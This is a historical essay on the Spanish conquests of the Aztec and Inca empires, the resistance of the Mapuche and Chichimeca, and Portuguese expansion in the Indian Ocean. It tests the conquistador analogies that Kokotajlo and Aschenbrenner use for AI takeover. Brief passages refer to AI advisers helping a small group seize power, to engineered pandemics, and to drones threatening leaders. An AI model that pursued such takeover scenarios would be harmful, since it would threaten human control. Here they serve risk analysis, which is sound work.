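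The Codex and the Spanish memoirs describe a stubborn and inventive defence. Mexica warriors stopped charging straight at the cannon. Instead they ran in zigzags and threw themselves flat when a gun was about to fire. They drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the brigantines. They cut gaps in the causeways and dug them out again each night after the Spaniards had filled them in during the day. Some warriors tied captured Spanish swords to long poles and used them against the horses.

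At the end of June 1521 these methods almost worked. The defenders lured a Spanish column over a badly filled gap, turned on it and captured more than 50 men, whom they sacrificed within sight of the Spanish camp. They announced that their gods would soon destroy the rest. Many of Cortés's allies went home, and for some days he could do little but hold his position. The allies came back when the predicted time had passed and the Spaniards were still there. Kokotajlo counts the prophecy among the Mexica's mistakes.

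Cortés also changed his methods. He ordered his allies to level the buildings and fill the canals as they advanced, which opened the ground for horses and cannon and removed the defenders' cover. By August the people in what remained of the city were starving.

Kokotajlo thinks that pikes were the best countermeasure available and that the Mexica never quite mastered them. Pikes would have helped in the open battles of 1519 and 1520, but less in the siege, where the fighting took place among houses and canals and the blockade did much of the damage. To break the blockade, the Mexica needed to beat the brigantines or split the alliance, and they split it for less than two weeks.

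### Whose war it was

Many recent historians attribute the fall of Tenochtitlan mainly to other indigenous peoples. According to HistoryNet's summary, Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive a civil war among native states. In this account, Moctezuma was a capable ruler, and both he and the Tlaxcalans thought they could use the Spaniards. Kirkus Reviews quotes Restall's description of "a brutal, messy war" that many groups drove for their own reasons.

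Restall's most striking example is the massacre at Cholula. In October 1519, on their way to the capital, the Spaniards detoured to Cholula and killed many of its leading men. Cortés told the emperor that he had acted to prevent treachery. But Cholula had recently abandoned an alliance with Tlaxcala to join the Mexica. Not Even Past, a history website, reports Restall's conclusion that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish the city for this, and that the Spanish captains were their puppets. Historians disagree about this. Townsend's account is closer to Cortés's own, as she writes that Cholula was the one city to mount a concerted attack on him during his march.

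Restall's view fits a wider trend. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent books on the subject, describes authors who use documents in indigenous languages and distrust popular explanations based on technology or disease. Prescott is the historian Kokotajlo read to check his post.

Townsend uses indigenous sources too, but she puts technology "front and center", including ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. Following the biologist Jared Diamond, she argues that the technological gap came from geography, because farmers in the Old World had protein-rich crops such as wheat and peas thousands of years before anyone had bred a useful form of maize, and so had longer to develop everything else. She thinks the Mexica saw at once that the newcomers' equipment was the problem.

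She also disputes the old story that the Mexica took Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl. Cortés never claimed this in his letters. In 1552 his former chaplain, who had never been to Mexico, became one of the first people to print the claim that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. The full Quetzalcoatl story first appears in the 1560s. If the story is false, Moctezuma's decision to let the Spaniards in has to be explained as a political judgement that went wrong.

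Ross Hassig, a historian of Aztec warfare, offers an explanation that reconciles the two accounts and seems the most convincing. Spanish horsemen and guns could break an enemy line, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit the gap, so their allies attacked through it. Tlaxcala had been fighting the Mexica for decades without coming close to their capital, so the Spaniards must have added something important. But they could not hold the city with their own weapons in 1520, and they would probably all have died that summer if Tlaxcala had turned them away. McCaa quotes a military history that called the victory "more political than military".

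Kokotajlo's comparison of 500 men with several million people is misleading, because the armies at the siege were of roughly similar size. The conquest does strengthen his scenario of AI advisers, which does not require Cortés to have been a genius. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reasons to think they were using the Spaniards against an old enemy, but after they won the war, the Spaniards ended up ruling the country.

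### The dispute over disease

The longest argument under Kokotajlo's post was about smallpox. Matthew Barnett objected that Old World diseases, rather than technology or strategy, had destroyed the American empires, since Europeans had some immunity and native Americans had none. He cited estimates that 90 to 95% of the native population had died, and wrote that the diseases were already endemic when Cortés and Pizarro arrived. He concluded that the AI risk to worry about was engineered pandemics.

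Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He added that even if disease had killed 90% of the population in Mexico, the odds would still have been extraordinary, because the winning force would have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times.

Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses and it can no longer act together. Another commenter summarized the dispute by saying that Kokotajlo treated a 90% loss of people as a 90% loss of power, while Barnett thought the loss of power was more like 99.9%. A third commenter argued that losses of 25% are usually enough to finish an army. Kokotajlo replied that, as he remembered it, the first epidemic had killed about half the population, not 90%. He thought the Black Death had killed a comparable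 share of Europeans without letting small bands of foreigners take over their governments, but admitted that he had not checked.

He partly conceded, adding "chaos and disruption" to his explanation as a possible third factor and limiting his conclusion to times when such conditions exist. He withdrew the limit after reading three history books, including Prescott's. By then he thought Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance of success without smallpox, and possibly better than 50%.

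Smallpox had been killing people in the Caribbean since December 1518, but McCaa reports that historians agree it first reached central Mexico with Narváez's fleet in the spring of 1520. A judge who sailed with the fleet recorded the outbreak that August.

| Date | The war | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| September 1519 | Tlaxcala allies with Cortés | Not yet in central Mexico |
| November 1519 | Cortés enters Tenochtitlan | Not yet in central Mexico |
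| April–May 1520 | Narváez lands | Breaks out near the coast |
| 30 June 1520 | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out | Spreading inland |
| September–October 1520 | Cortés rebuilds his army | Reaches Tenochtitlan |
| Late November or early December 1520 | Cortés wins over subject towns | Kills Cuitlahuac |
| May 1521 | The siege begins | The first wave has passed |

Barnett was therefore wrong about the timing in Mexico. Disease cannot explain why Tlaxcala joined Cortés or how he captured Moctezuma. Barnett's death toll was also much too high for 1520. The figure of about 90% is the toll from roughly a century of repeated epidemics, and the University of Minnesota's *Smallpox and catastrophe* rates the outbreaks of 1545–46 and 1577–79 as more severe than the first.

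Historians disagree about how many people died in the smallpox epidemic of 1520. Francis Brooks argued that it was mild, no worse than smallpox in Europe at the time. McCaa went back to Brooks's sources, added others in Nahuatl, and concluded that the death rate was several times the European one but below 50 percent. He traces the claim that more than half of the population died in most provinces to a careless copy of a friar's manuscript. The friar had written that half died in some provinces and a little less in others.

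So the fall in numbers was much smaller than Barnett assumed and not far from Kokotajlo's estimate of half. It also affected both sides, since nearly all of Cortés's soldiers were indigenous too. Maxixcatzin, who had kept Tlaxcala loyal, was among the dead. But the epidemic killed many rulers at a critical moment. A new Mexica ruler normally secured his position by raiding the subject towns until they accepted him. McCaa argues that Cuitlahuac's sudden death left his young successor, Cuauhtemoc, no time to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one at a time. In 1522 Cortés wrote to the emperor that many chiefs were dying of smallpox and that their people wanted him to choose the replacements. (He had an interest in saying so, because he had no authority to appoint anyone.)

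Kokotajlo had said he would concede if historians found that the disorder caused by disease had made people more willing to accept the Spaniards' proposals. McCaa's evidence suggests that this happened in late 1520, when the most important alliance was already a year old. Barnett was right that damage to coordination matters more than the number of deaths, and losses far below 90% were enough to cause that damage. Nobody can say whether Cortés would have won without the epidemic. The Mexica had beaten him before it reached their city, but at that time he had far fewer allies and no brigantines on the lake.

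### What "conquest" meant in 1521

In August 1521 Cortés held a ruined city and a claim to the tribute it had collected. Most people in central Mexico still lived under their own local rulers, and there were at most a few thousand Spaniards to govern them. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. That took much longer than the war. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick quote the historian John Elliott, who dates the conquest of the American mainland, including Peru, to 1519–1540 and says that even then Spanish authority was more effective in some regions than in others.

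A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* went further and denied that the Spaniards had conquered Mexico in the usual sense. He said Cortés had helped to destroy a fairly new and very unpopular empire. He thought people were instead picturing something like the German occupation of Poland. Kokotajlo replied that the important moment was the last one at which the losers could still have thrown the invaders out. If that moment had passed by 1521, Mexico had lost by then, even if the consequences took years to arrive.

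This is a sensible definition for thinking about AI, but it is hard to say when the moment passed. Tlaxcala and its neighbours could probably have overwhelmed the Spaniards if they had turned on them in 1522, though Spain could have sent more. They would have needed to act together, and many had just fought on opposite sides. Their chances shrank as more settlers arrived, and the epidemic of 1545 killed even more people than the smallpox of 1520.

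## Pizarro in Peru and the Spanish campaigns that stalled

Francisco Pizarro's victory in Peru looks even less likely than Cortés's in Mexico. The Inca empire stretched along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to northern Chile. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts its population at eight to ten million, only about 100,000 of them ethnic Incas. Pizarro captured the emperor in an afternoon and the capital a year later, but Inca rulers held out in the mountains until 1572.

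Kokotajlo says Pizarro had 168 men, while Aschenbrenner says he had about 300. Both figures are roughly right, but for different dates. Pizarro had 260 men on the coast in 1532, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*. He left some of them to hold a new settlement and took 168 into the mountains, including 62 on horseback, and captured the emperor there. After reinforcements arrived, about 300 Spaniards marched on the capital, Cuzco, and took it. The figures of 168 and 300 both exclude the indigenous allies and the Spaniards who came later.

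### The ambush at Cajamarca

An epidemic, possibly smallpox, reached the Andes before Pizarro's army. It probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac around 1527, along with the son he had chosen to succeed him. Another son, Huascar, took power in Cuzco, while his half-brother Atahualpa stayed in the north with much of the army. In the civil war that followed, which Sheppard describes in *The Inca Civil War*, Atahualpa's generals captured Huascar in April 1532, just before Pizarro marched inland. Disease had thus helped to divide the empire before its war with the Spanish began, whereas smallpox reached Mexico a year into the war there.

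Atahualpa knew the Spaniards were coming and invited them to meet him at the town of Cajamarca. According to the textbook account in Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he planned to trap them, take their horses and best men for his own army, and kill the rest. He had about 40,000 soldiers nearby. Some of Pizarro's men suspected a trap. Espino López (2019), in *Plata y sangre*, a military history of the conquest, reports that they grumbled about climbing into the enemy's hands when they could have waited on the plains.

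Pizarro set his own trap first, putting cannon on a platform in the town square and hiding horsemen in the buildings around it, according to Portal (2019), a University of Texas magazine. His men waited through the night and the next day, 16 November, so frightened that some wet themselves. Late in the afternoon Atahualpa came in on a litter with several thousand lightly armed attendants, leaving most of his soldiers outside the town. A friar urged him to accept Christianity and handed him a prayer book, which Atahualpa threw on the ground. Pizarro gave the signal, the gunners fired, and the horsemen charged.

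The crowd could not get out of the walled square, and the Spaniards killed at least 2,000 people. They took Atahualpa alive, and no Spaniard died. The army outside scattered without a fight.

### Why the first blow worked

Guns can have killed only a few of Atahualpa's retinue, although Kokotajlo writes that a volley of gunfire killed them. Pizarro had about a dozen harquebuses, an early kind of musket, and PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* describes their effect as mainly psychological because they were so slow to load. The Spaniards did most of the killing with swords and lances. An Inca club could bruise a man in a steel helmet but seldom killed him, and the Incas' quilted armour did not stop a steel blade.

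The military historian John Guilmartin considered these hand weapons the foundation of Spanish success because horses, guns and tactics all depended on them. Restall quotes him in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, and Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces the passage. Restall thought a steel sword was worth more than a horse, a gun and a war dog together. The sword was well suited to a surprise attack in a crowded square, where there was no room to use a sling.

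The History Blog's *Incas slaughtered without swords* (2010) reports that anthropologists studied 258 skeletons from two cemeteries near Lima and found more injuries from guns, lances, maces and local weapons than from swords. This complicates Guilmartin's argument about steel. But many of the people using local weapons must have been Andeans fighting for the Spaniards or in the civil war, so the skeletons are better evidence that Spanish chroniclers left out their allies than that Guilmartin was wrong.

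Better weapons explain the massacre, but they don't explain why tens of thousands of Inca soldiers left a few hundred Spaniards alone for the next eight months. The empire's generals and officials took orders from the emperor, Atahualpa, who hoped to save his life and ordered them to send gold and not to attack. One of his best generals, Chalcuchimac, came to Cajamarca to see him, and the Spaniards seized the general too. Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro arrived in April 1533 with about 150 more men. In July, after receiving the gold, Pizarro had Atahualpa executed.

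Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa is the closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's suggestion of using tiny drones to threaten every opposing leader. Holding Atahualpa gave Pizarro time to collect a fortune and almost double his force, but it did not make the Inca army surrender. After Pizarro had him executed, the Inca general Quizquiz fought the Spaniards on the road to Cuzco. At Vilcaconga, his troops attacked an advance party on a slope too steep for its tired horses to charge, and killed five or six Spaniards before help arrived.

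By then Pizarro had many allies. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered within living memory, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, joined him to end Inca rule. In Cuzco, Huascar's supporters welcomed anyone who would drive out Atahualpa's army. Pizarro entered the city on 15 November 1533, one day short of a year after the ambush, and made Huascar's young half-brother Manco emperor, intending to rule through him.

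### Manco Inca's rising

Manco cooperated for about two years. Pizarro's brothers then imprisoned and abused him, and in 1536 he escaped and raised an army that Spanish witnesses put at 100,000 men or more. On 6 May it attacked Cuzco. About 190 Spaniards held the city, with some 80 horses and a larger number of indigenous allies. Slingers wrapped red-hot stones in cotton and shot them into the thatched roofs, and most of the city burned.

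The Incas had been watching how the Spaniards fought. They dug pits and flooded fields to stop the horses, and threw bolas (weights joined by cords) to tangle their legs. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui found a more effective method in the mountains between Cuzco and Lima. He let a Spanish column ride deep into a narrow gorge, closed both ends, and had his men roll boulders down on it. The riders could not charge or turn round. Francisco Pizarro sent four relief columns from Lima over the following months, and Quizo destroyed all four. Few of the Spaniards escaped, and Quizo killed more of them than Pizarro had commanded at Cajamarca.

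Manco's men also used captured equipment when Hernando Pizarro attacked their base at Ollantaytambo. Manco rode a Spanish horse and carried a lance, and some of his men wore Spanish helmets and fired Spanish guns with powder that prisoners had prepared. The defenders also diverted a river to flood the plain under Hernando's horses, and they drove him off. But Manco had only the horses and guns he could capture, and no time to breed a herd or train more than a few riders.

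Quizo's methods also worked much better in the mountains than on flat ground. In August 1536 he came down to the coast and attacked Lima. He led the assault himself, and the Spanish cavalry caught him in the open and killed him along with many of his officers. At Cuzco the Spaniards could still ride out and fight on level ground near the city. They had retaken Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above it, in late May, although a slingstone killed Juan Pizarro in the attempt.

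The outcome of the siege then depended on which side could keep an army in the field longer. Most of Manco's soldiers were farmers, and many went home when it was time to plant. Some highland peoples sided with the Spaniards, and ships brought more men from Panama and Mexico. Manco gave up the siege early in 1537, shortly before Almagro returned from Chile with several hundred men.

The Incas found an effective way to counter Spanish cavalry about three and a half years after Cajamarca. That was fairly quick, but by then the Spaniards had held the capital for more than two years and won over much of the population.

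### Forty years to firm control

Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep forested valleys north-west of Cuzco, and set up a small independent state. According to *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, at Oncoy in 1538 he surrounded and defeated a Spanish force that had advanced too fast and was exhausted. He raided the route between Cuzco and Lima so often that the Spaniards founded a new town to protect the road. They invaded Vilcabamba twice in the late 1530s and captured his son Titu Cusi and his principal wife, but Manco escaped into the forest both times. Spanish fugitives he had sheltered murdered him in about 1544, hoping to earn a pardon.

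The Spaniards themselves caused much of the delay that followed. They fought a series of civil wars between 1537 and 1554, in which Almagro, Francisco Pizarro and Gonzalo Pizarro all died. Espino López counts 560 horses at the battle of Las Salinas in 1538 and 800 at Jaquijahuana ten years later, compared with the 62 that Francisco Pizarro had at Cajamarca. The colonists could have sent far larger forces into Vilcabamba if they had not been fighting one another.

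The Spanish also tried to buy the Incas out. In 1557 Manco's son Sayri Tupac left Vilcabamba in return for one of the richest estates near Cuzco, but he died within a few years. Titu Cusi, who had returned to Vilcabamba as a boy, now ruled there. In 1566 he signed a treaty accepting Spanish sovereignty and Christian missionaries, but he stayed in Vilcabamba. After his death his followers killed a missionary and then a Spanish envoy, and the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, sent in several hundred Spaniards with Cañari and Chachapoya allies. They occupied the town of Vilcabamba on 24 June 1572. The officer Martín García Oñaz de Loyola captured the last emperor, Tupac Amaru, in the jungle, and Toledo had him beheaded in Cuzco on 24 September.

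Kokotajlo also dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572. The Spaniards controlled most of the people and nearly all the wealth long before then, so it would be unfair to say that Peru resisted successfully for 40 years. But Pizarro's men took more than a year to conquer the empire, and they could have lost it in 1536.

### The Mapuche of Chile

Kokotajlo argues that luck does not explain the conquistadors' success, because they did not have many failures for every success. Restall, however, writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, citing early attempts to conquer Yucatán and the Pizarros' expedition into the Amazon. Some of the failures involved people who had succeeded elsewhere.

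Pedro de Valdivia had fought in Italy and for the Pizarros in Peru before setting out to conquer Chile in 1540. Espino López notes that the Spaniards used many more horses per man there than they had in Peru. Valdivia founded Santiago within a year. In 1550 he crossed into the country of the Mapuche, who lived in scattered farming communities around the Biobío River and farther south. They had no king or capital. Each group had its own chiefs, and several might choose a common leader for a war. Inca armies sent in their direction a few generations earlier had got no farther than central Chile.

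One of these leaders, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's captive and had looked after his horses. He had learned that horses tire and that cavalry charges weaken after the first few. At Tucapel in December 1553 he sent in his warriors one group at a time, each withdrawing to broken ground as a fresh one came forward. By the end of the day Valdivia and his 50 or so Spanish companions were dead. Two months later, on the hill of Marihueñu, Mapuche warriors pulled riders from their saddles with nooses tied to long poles.

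The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557, but his death made little difference to the war. Other groups chose other leaders. The Mapuche also captured and bred horses, and by the end of the century they had their own cavalry. Espino López gives this as one reason horses were not decisive in Chile and the war seemed endless.

In 1592 García Oñaz de Loyola, the officer who had captured Tupac Amaru, became governor of Chile. In December 1598 Mapuche horsemen surprised his camp at Curalaba at dawn and killed him and nearly all his men. Over the next six years the Mapuche destroyed seven towns south of the Biobío or forced the Spaniards to abandon them. Spain then paid for a permanent army in Chile, and in 1641 it accepted the river as a frontier. Fighting continued afterwards, but the Mapuche kept most of their land until the Chilean army occupied it between 1861 and 1883, with modern rifles, railways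 and the telegraph.

### The Chichimeca war

"Chichimeca" was a loose name for several peoples of Mexico's dry northern plateau, such as the Zacatecos and the Guachichiles. Most of them hunted and gathered in small bands. The Spaniards had little interest in the region until 1546, when they found silver at Zacatecas. Their wagons then had to cross hundreds of kilometres of open country, where Chichimeca bands attacked them from about 1550.

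The attackers were superb archers whose arrows could pierce mail. They usually struck at a narrow pass, early or late in the day, and left before anyone could organise a pursuit. Later they stole horses and raided farther from home. The Spaniards escorted the wagons and built a chain of small forts along the roads. From the late 1560s they tried all-out war, but there was no town to besiege and few crops to burn. The soldiers made up for their poor pay by selling captives as slaves. The captives were often people who had not raided anyone, and this gave more bands a reason to fight.

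After 1585 a new viceroy, the Marquis of Villamanrique, stopped the slave-taking and withdrew many of the soldiers. He offered the bands regular supplies of food, clothing, cattle and tools if they settled in peace. Most accepted within about five years, and the arrangement cost less than the war. His successor sent some 400 families from Tlaxcala, Cortés's old ally, to live beside the bands and show them how to farm. It took Spain 40 years to gain control of the north, and it did so through these measures rather than its weapons.

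### Empires and dispersed peoples

| Opponent | Political organisation | Emperor captured | Capital taken | How the main resistance ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica | Empire with a capital and tributary towns | 1519 | 1521 | The capital fell in 1521 |
| Inca | Empire with provinces, officials and roads | 1532 | 1533 | Vilcabamba fell in 1572 |
| Mapuche | Independent communities with temporary war leaders | (none) | (none) | Spain accepted a frontier in 1641, and Chile took the land by 1883 |
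| Chichimeca | Small, mostly nomadic bands | (none) | (none) | Payments brought peace around 1590 |

The two empires fell much faster than the two dispersed peoples. Macmillan extends the pattern to the Maya of Yucatán, some of whom stayed independent until the end of the seventeenth century. This pattern makes sense because an empire has a ruler whose capture can paralyse it and subjects who may want to change sides. Its conquerors can also take over its existing taxes, roads and storehouses. The Spanish could capture nothing similar from a band of Chichimeca archers, and a chief who surrendered could not commit the people of the next valley to peace.

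The Incas and the Mapuche took about the same time to learn to defeat Spanish forces, so speed of learning does not explain why Spain conquered Peru but stalled in Chile. Manco's generals destroyed the relief columns about three and a half years after Cajamarca, and the Mapuche defeated Valdivia less than four years after he invaded their country. But by the time the Incas had learned, the Spaniards were living in their capital, while the Mapuche had lost little that they could not do without. Spain's weaker interest in poor and distant places may partly explain the outcome in Chile, but it does not explain why Spain struggled against the Chichimeca, who lived beside some of the richest silver mines in the world.

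The pattern has several exceptions. The Spaniards subdued the Taíno of Hispaniola, who lived under a number of separate chiefs, in about ten years. Between 1537 and 1539, fewer than 200 Spaniards overran the Muisca of highland Colombia, who had two main rulers and several independent ones. Neither people had an emperor to capture, but both were settled farmers who could not easily leave their island or high plateau. The small Maya kingdom of the Itza had a king and an island capital, yet it survived until 1697 because it lay deep in the forest, far from any Spanish base. In the Mixtón war of 1540 to 1542 in western Mexico, the rebels had no central government, but they gathered in hilltop forts, which the Spaniards and their allies took one by one. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's chief captains, died in the campaign.

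Centralisation seems to have made rapid conquest easier without being necessary for it. It mattered more whether the defenders had somewhere to retreat, and whether the Spaniards could do decisive damage before the defenders adapted. Central command could also help the defenders, since only an emperor could have raised the army that nearly retook Cuzco. Pizarro benefited because the Inca generals would not move without orders from Atahualpa, but a modern government can name successors and delegate authority in advance, so that others can act when the leader cannot.

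## The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque is important to Kokotajlo's argument because he had fewer obvious advantages than Cortés or Pizarro. The people he fought had steel, horses and gunpowder, and they had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. In several battles they had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso until the day he started writing his post. He wanted a third example, predicted that other Europeans of the time had done something similar, and found Afonso. A successful prediction is better evidence than a hand-picked case, but anyone who searches for conquerors will find successes more easily than failures.

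### Port by port, 1507 to 1515

King Manuel of Portugal wanted to control three narrow passages that carried much of Asia's sea trade. The island city of Hormuz lay at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, Aden was near the entrance to the Red Sea, and Malacca was on the strait leading to China and the Spice Islands. Afonso de Albuquerque added Goa, on India's west coast, as a permanent base.

| Target | Date | Attackers | Defenders | Result |
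|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz | September 1507 | 460 men, 6 ships | 30,000 men, 400 ships | Tribute, but no lasting hold |
| Goa | February 1510 | 1,600 Portuguese, over 2,000 local allies | Small garrison, then 40,000 men | Taken, then lost in May |
| Goa | November 1510 | 1,680 Portuguese, 34 ships | 8,000 to 10,000 men, 200 cannon | Taken for good |
| Malacca | July–August 1511 | About 1,200 men, including Indian auxiliaries | Perhaps 20,000 men | Taken |
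| Aden | March 1513 | 1,700 Portuguese, 800 Indians, 20 ships | Unknown | Failed |
| Hormuz | Spring 1515 | About 1,500 Portuguese, 700 Indians, 27 ships | Little resistance | Taken |

(The defenders' numbers come mainly from Portuguese accounts and may be too high.)

At Hormuz in 1507, Afonso's guns wrecked the fleet in the harbour, and the king's ministers agreed to pay tribute and let him build a fort. But his captains wanted to hunt merchant ships rather than build it. Three of them deserted, and he had to leave in early 1508. The quarrels among the Portuguese delayed the capture of Hormuz by seven years, although Kokotajlo is impressed that the conquistadors won while fighting one another.

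In January 1510 Afonso took part in a disastrous attack on Calicut, the leading port of Kerala in south-west India. Timoji, a local sea captain, then suggested attacking Goa instead, which belonged to the sultanate of Bijapur. The Portuguese took it almost without a fight in February, but Bijapur's army drove them out in May, and the monsoon trapped their ships in the river until August. Afonso returned with reinforcements and stormed the city on 25 November. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) reports that both sides used artillery and that many of the defenders were Turks or renegade Christians from Venice and Genoa.

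Malacca was an independent sultanate with war elephants and a great many guns, most of them small. The Portuguese seized the bridge in the middle of the city on 25 July 1511 but could not hold it. They took it again on 10 August, and the rest of the city fell two weeks later. Some foreign merchants who disliked the sultan helped the Portuguese. The sultan escaped, and he and his heirs attacked Malacca repeatedly over the following decades.

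At Aden in March 1513, too many men climbed the scaling ladders at once, and the ladders broke. The soldiers already on the walls had to fight without support, and Afonso gave up the attack. He returned to Hormuz in 1515, had the most powerful minister of its king killed and finished the fort. He died off Goa that December, after learning that his rivals at court had persuaded the king of Portugal to replace him.

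### The claims by Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner

Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513. At the end of that year, Afonso held only two of the four ports, Goa and Malacca. He had just failed to take Aden and did not yet control Hormuz. By 1515 he had gained Hormuz but still not Aden.

Kokotajlo says the Portuguese aimed to stop anyone else from trading in the region, but they never achieved this. They could not close the Red Sea because they did not hold Aden. Muslim merchants from Kerala kept trading with the Red Sea ports and with Gujarat, a rich sultanate in western India. The Portuguese did not gain Gujarat's port of Diu until Sultan Bahadur Shah ceded it in 1535, and Ghosh (2025) describes the port as booming in the meantime.

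Aschenbrenner writes that about 1,000 Portuguese "conquered the Indian Ocean". That figure is fair for a single attack, though a little low for most of those in the table. But Portugal sent new ships nearly every year and, according to the website Weapons and Warfare, committed a few thousand men. Afonso also had Indian soldiers and sailors in nearly all his campaigns. With these forces he captured a few ports thousands of kilometres apart, so "conquered the Indian Ocean" is a large exaggeration.

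Kokotajlo also treats the three conquests as examples of non-state groups defeating states, since the conquerors received limited support from home. This fits Cortés, who was disobeying his governor, much better than Afonso. The king appointed Afonso governor of Portuguese India, and the crown supplied most of his ships and men.

### Heavy guns at sea and forts on the shore

The Portuguese had their clearest technical advantage at sea. Most merchant ships in the Indian Ocean carried few weapons, and many had planks sewn together with coconut fibre, which made heavy guns hard to mount. Vasco da Gama, who reached India by sea in 1498, reported that the merchant shipping was unarmed. In 1500 the crown sent 13 well-armed ships under Pedro Álvares Cabral, according to the magazine AramcoWorld. The king told Cabral to avoid close combat and use his artillery to make hostile ships surrender.

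Subrahmanyam and Parker describe a battle off south-west India in 1502. Vicente Sodré's eight warships and ten smaller merchant vessels faced about 20 large Indian ships and 70 small ones.

1. He put his ships in a line, one behind another, so that each could fire its side guns without hitting the next.
2. They sailed through the Indian fleet. The heavy guns fired at the waterline, while lighter ones fired at the masts and the men on deck.
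3. The gunners reloaded quickly from bags of powder that they had measured out beforehand.
4. The line turned round and did the same again.

The Indian ships also had guns, but they were too small to damage the Portuguese hulls. Several Indian ships sank, and the rest fled.

This advantage was smaller against an enemy with better guns. In March 1508 a fleet from Mamluk Egypt joined ships from Diu and Kerala and beat a Portuguese squadron at Chaul, south of modern Mumbai. A heavy gun on a ship from Diu holed the flagship at the waterline, and its commander, the viceroy's son, died. The Portuguese were short of gunpowder, so it is unclear how much the result reflects the two sides' equipment. The viceroy destroyed most of the Egyptian fleet off Diu in February 1509. Subrahmanyam and Parker attribute the Egyptians' defeat to tactics rather than technology, because the ships from Diu had abandoned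 them.

On land, the Portuguese relied on forts next to the water. The earliest had tall medieval towers, but later ones had low, thick walls and projecting corners that let gunners fire along the face of the wall. A small garrison could hold such a fort for months if ships kept bringing food and powder. Subrahmanyam and Parker consider the artillery fortress the one European military advantage that worked everywhere.

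Portuguese ships and forts helped little inland. The historian Roger Lee de Jesus notes that most studies of Portuguese superiority look at naval gunnery and neglect land warfare. Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of a book he co-edited, concludes that whatever advantage Portugal had in western India did not let it take and hold large territories. In 1632 the Mughals, who ruled most of northern India, besieged and captured the Portuguese settlement at Hughli in Bengal.

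### The voyages that came first

Portugal had been preparing for decades, though not always with India in mind. It captured Ceuta, in Morocco, in 1415. Its sailors passed Cape Bojador, on the Saharan coast, in 1434, built a fort at Elmina in what is now Ghana in 1482, and rounded the southern tip of Africa in 1488. On these voyages they learned to find their latitude from the sun and stars, use the Atlantic winds, and supply small forts by sea.

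Kokotajlo says the Portuguese had been sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts for more than a hundred years, though only 91 years passed between the capture of Ceuta in 1415 and the plan of 1506. King João II reportedly tried heavy guns on small ships in the 1480s, which would put the fielding time at roughly 20 years for the guns and 90 for the whole system, including the sailors' experience. The Portuguese took several generations to acquire the experience that Kokotajlo credits for the conquistadors' success.

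### Ottoman fleets and gunners

The Ottoman empire was the strongest naval power to challenge the Portuguese in the western Indian Ocean. It conquered Egypt in 1517, and that year its forces helped turn the Portuguese back at Jeddah, the port for Mecca. In 1538 an Ottoman fleet took Aden and then joined Gujarat's army in besieging Diu, but the Portuguese garrison held out.

In 1552 the admiral Piri Reis sailed from Suez with four large sailing ships and 25 galleys. He sacked Muscat but could not take the fort at Hormuz, and the sultan had him executed. The sultan sent Seydi Ali Reis to bring the remaining galleys home. Seydi Ali lost several to the Portuguese in 1554, and storms blew the rest to India. Galleys were useful close to shore, but they could carry fewer heavy guns than a Portuguese warship and coped badly with the open ocean.

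The Ottomans had more lasting success by exporting their skills. Survivors of the Egyptian fleet found work in Gujarat, and so many men from the eastern Mediterranean lived in Diu that the Portuguese named a district after them. Seydi Ali briefly commanded a battery for a ruler in Sind, in what is now Pakistan. Subrahmanyam and Parker estimate that about 5,000 European renegades were also working for local rulers by 1600. Indian gunmakers learned quickly. Afonso told his king in 1513 that Goa was making better iron guns than Germany.

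### The Ming navy

The Portuguese did much worse against Ming China. Their first official fleet reached Guangzhou in 1517. Two years later another captain built a fort on the coast without permission and bought kidnapped children, which infuriated Chinese officials. The exiled sultan of Malacca had also asked for help from the emperor, whom he recognized as his overlord.

In 1521 the Ming ordered the foreigners to leave. When some Portuguese ships stayed to trade, an official named Wang Hong blockaded them at Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong, with about 50 vessels. The Portuguese guns kept the Chinese at a distance for a while, but Wang used fire ships, and the remaining Portuguese escaped when the wind changed. Another Portuguese squadron of five or six ships arrived in 1522. The Chinese destroyed or captured two of them and drove away the rest.

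Chinese officials also obtained Portuguese cannon and found people who knew how to make them. They copied a type that loaded from the back, which let a crew fire quickly by swapping in chambers already filled with powder and shot. They called these guns *folangji*, from their word for "Franks", or Europeans. Government workshops were making them by the mid-1520s, and a Chinese coastal defence manual of 1562 includes a picture of one.

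In China, the Portuguese advantage lasted about four years after the first official visit, if it existed at all. The Ming had far more ships and were fighting close to home. In the 1550s local officials let the Portuguese settle at Macau, but as tenants who paid rent and customs duties and accepted Chinese authority.

### Passes, tolls and ports

Portugal's ships and forts gave it a system for taxing other people's trade. Scroll.in's *A historian re-examines India's past through its relationship with the Indian Ocean* describes the system's main elements as the *cartaz*, the *armada* and the *cafila*. A merchant bought a pass, the *cartaz*, which usually required him to stop at a Portuguese port and pay duty. Armed fleets, the *armadas*, seized ships without passes, and merchant ships often sailed in escorted convoys, called *cafilas*.

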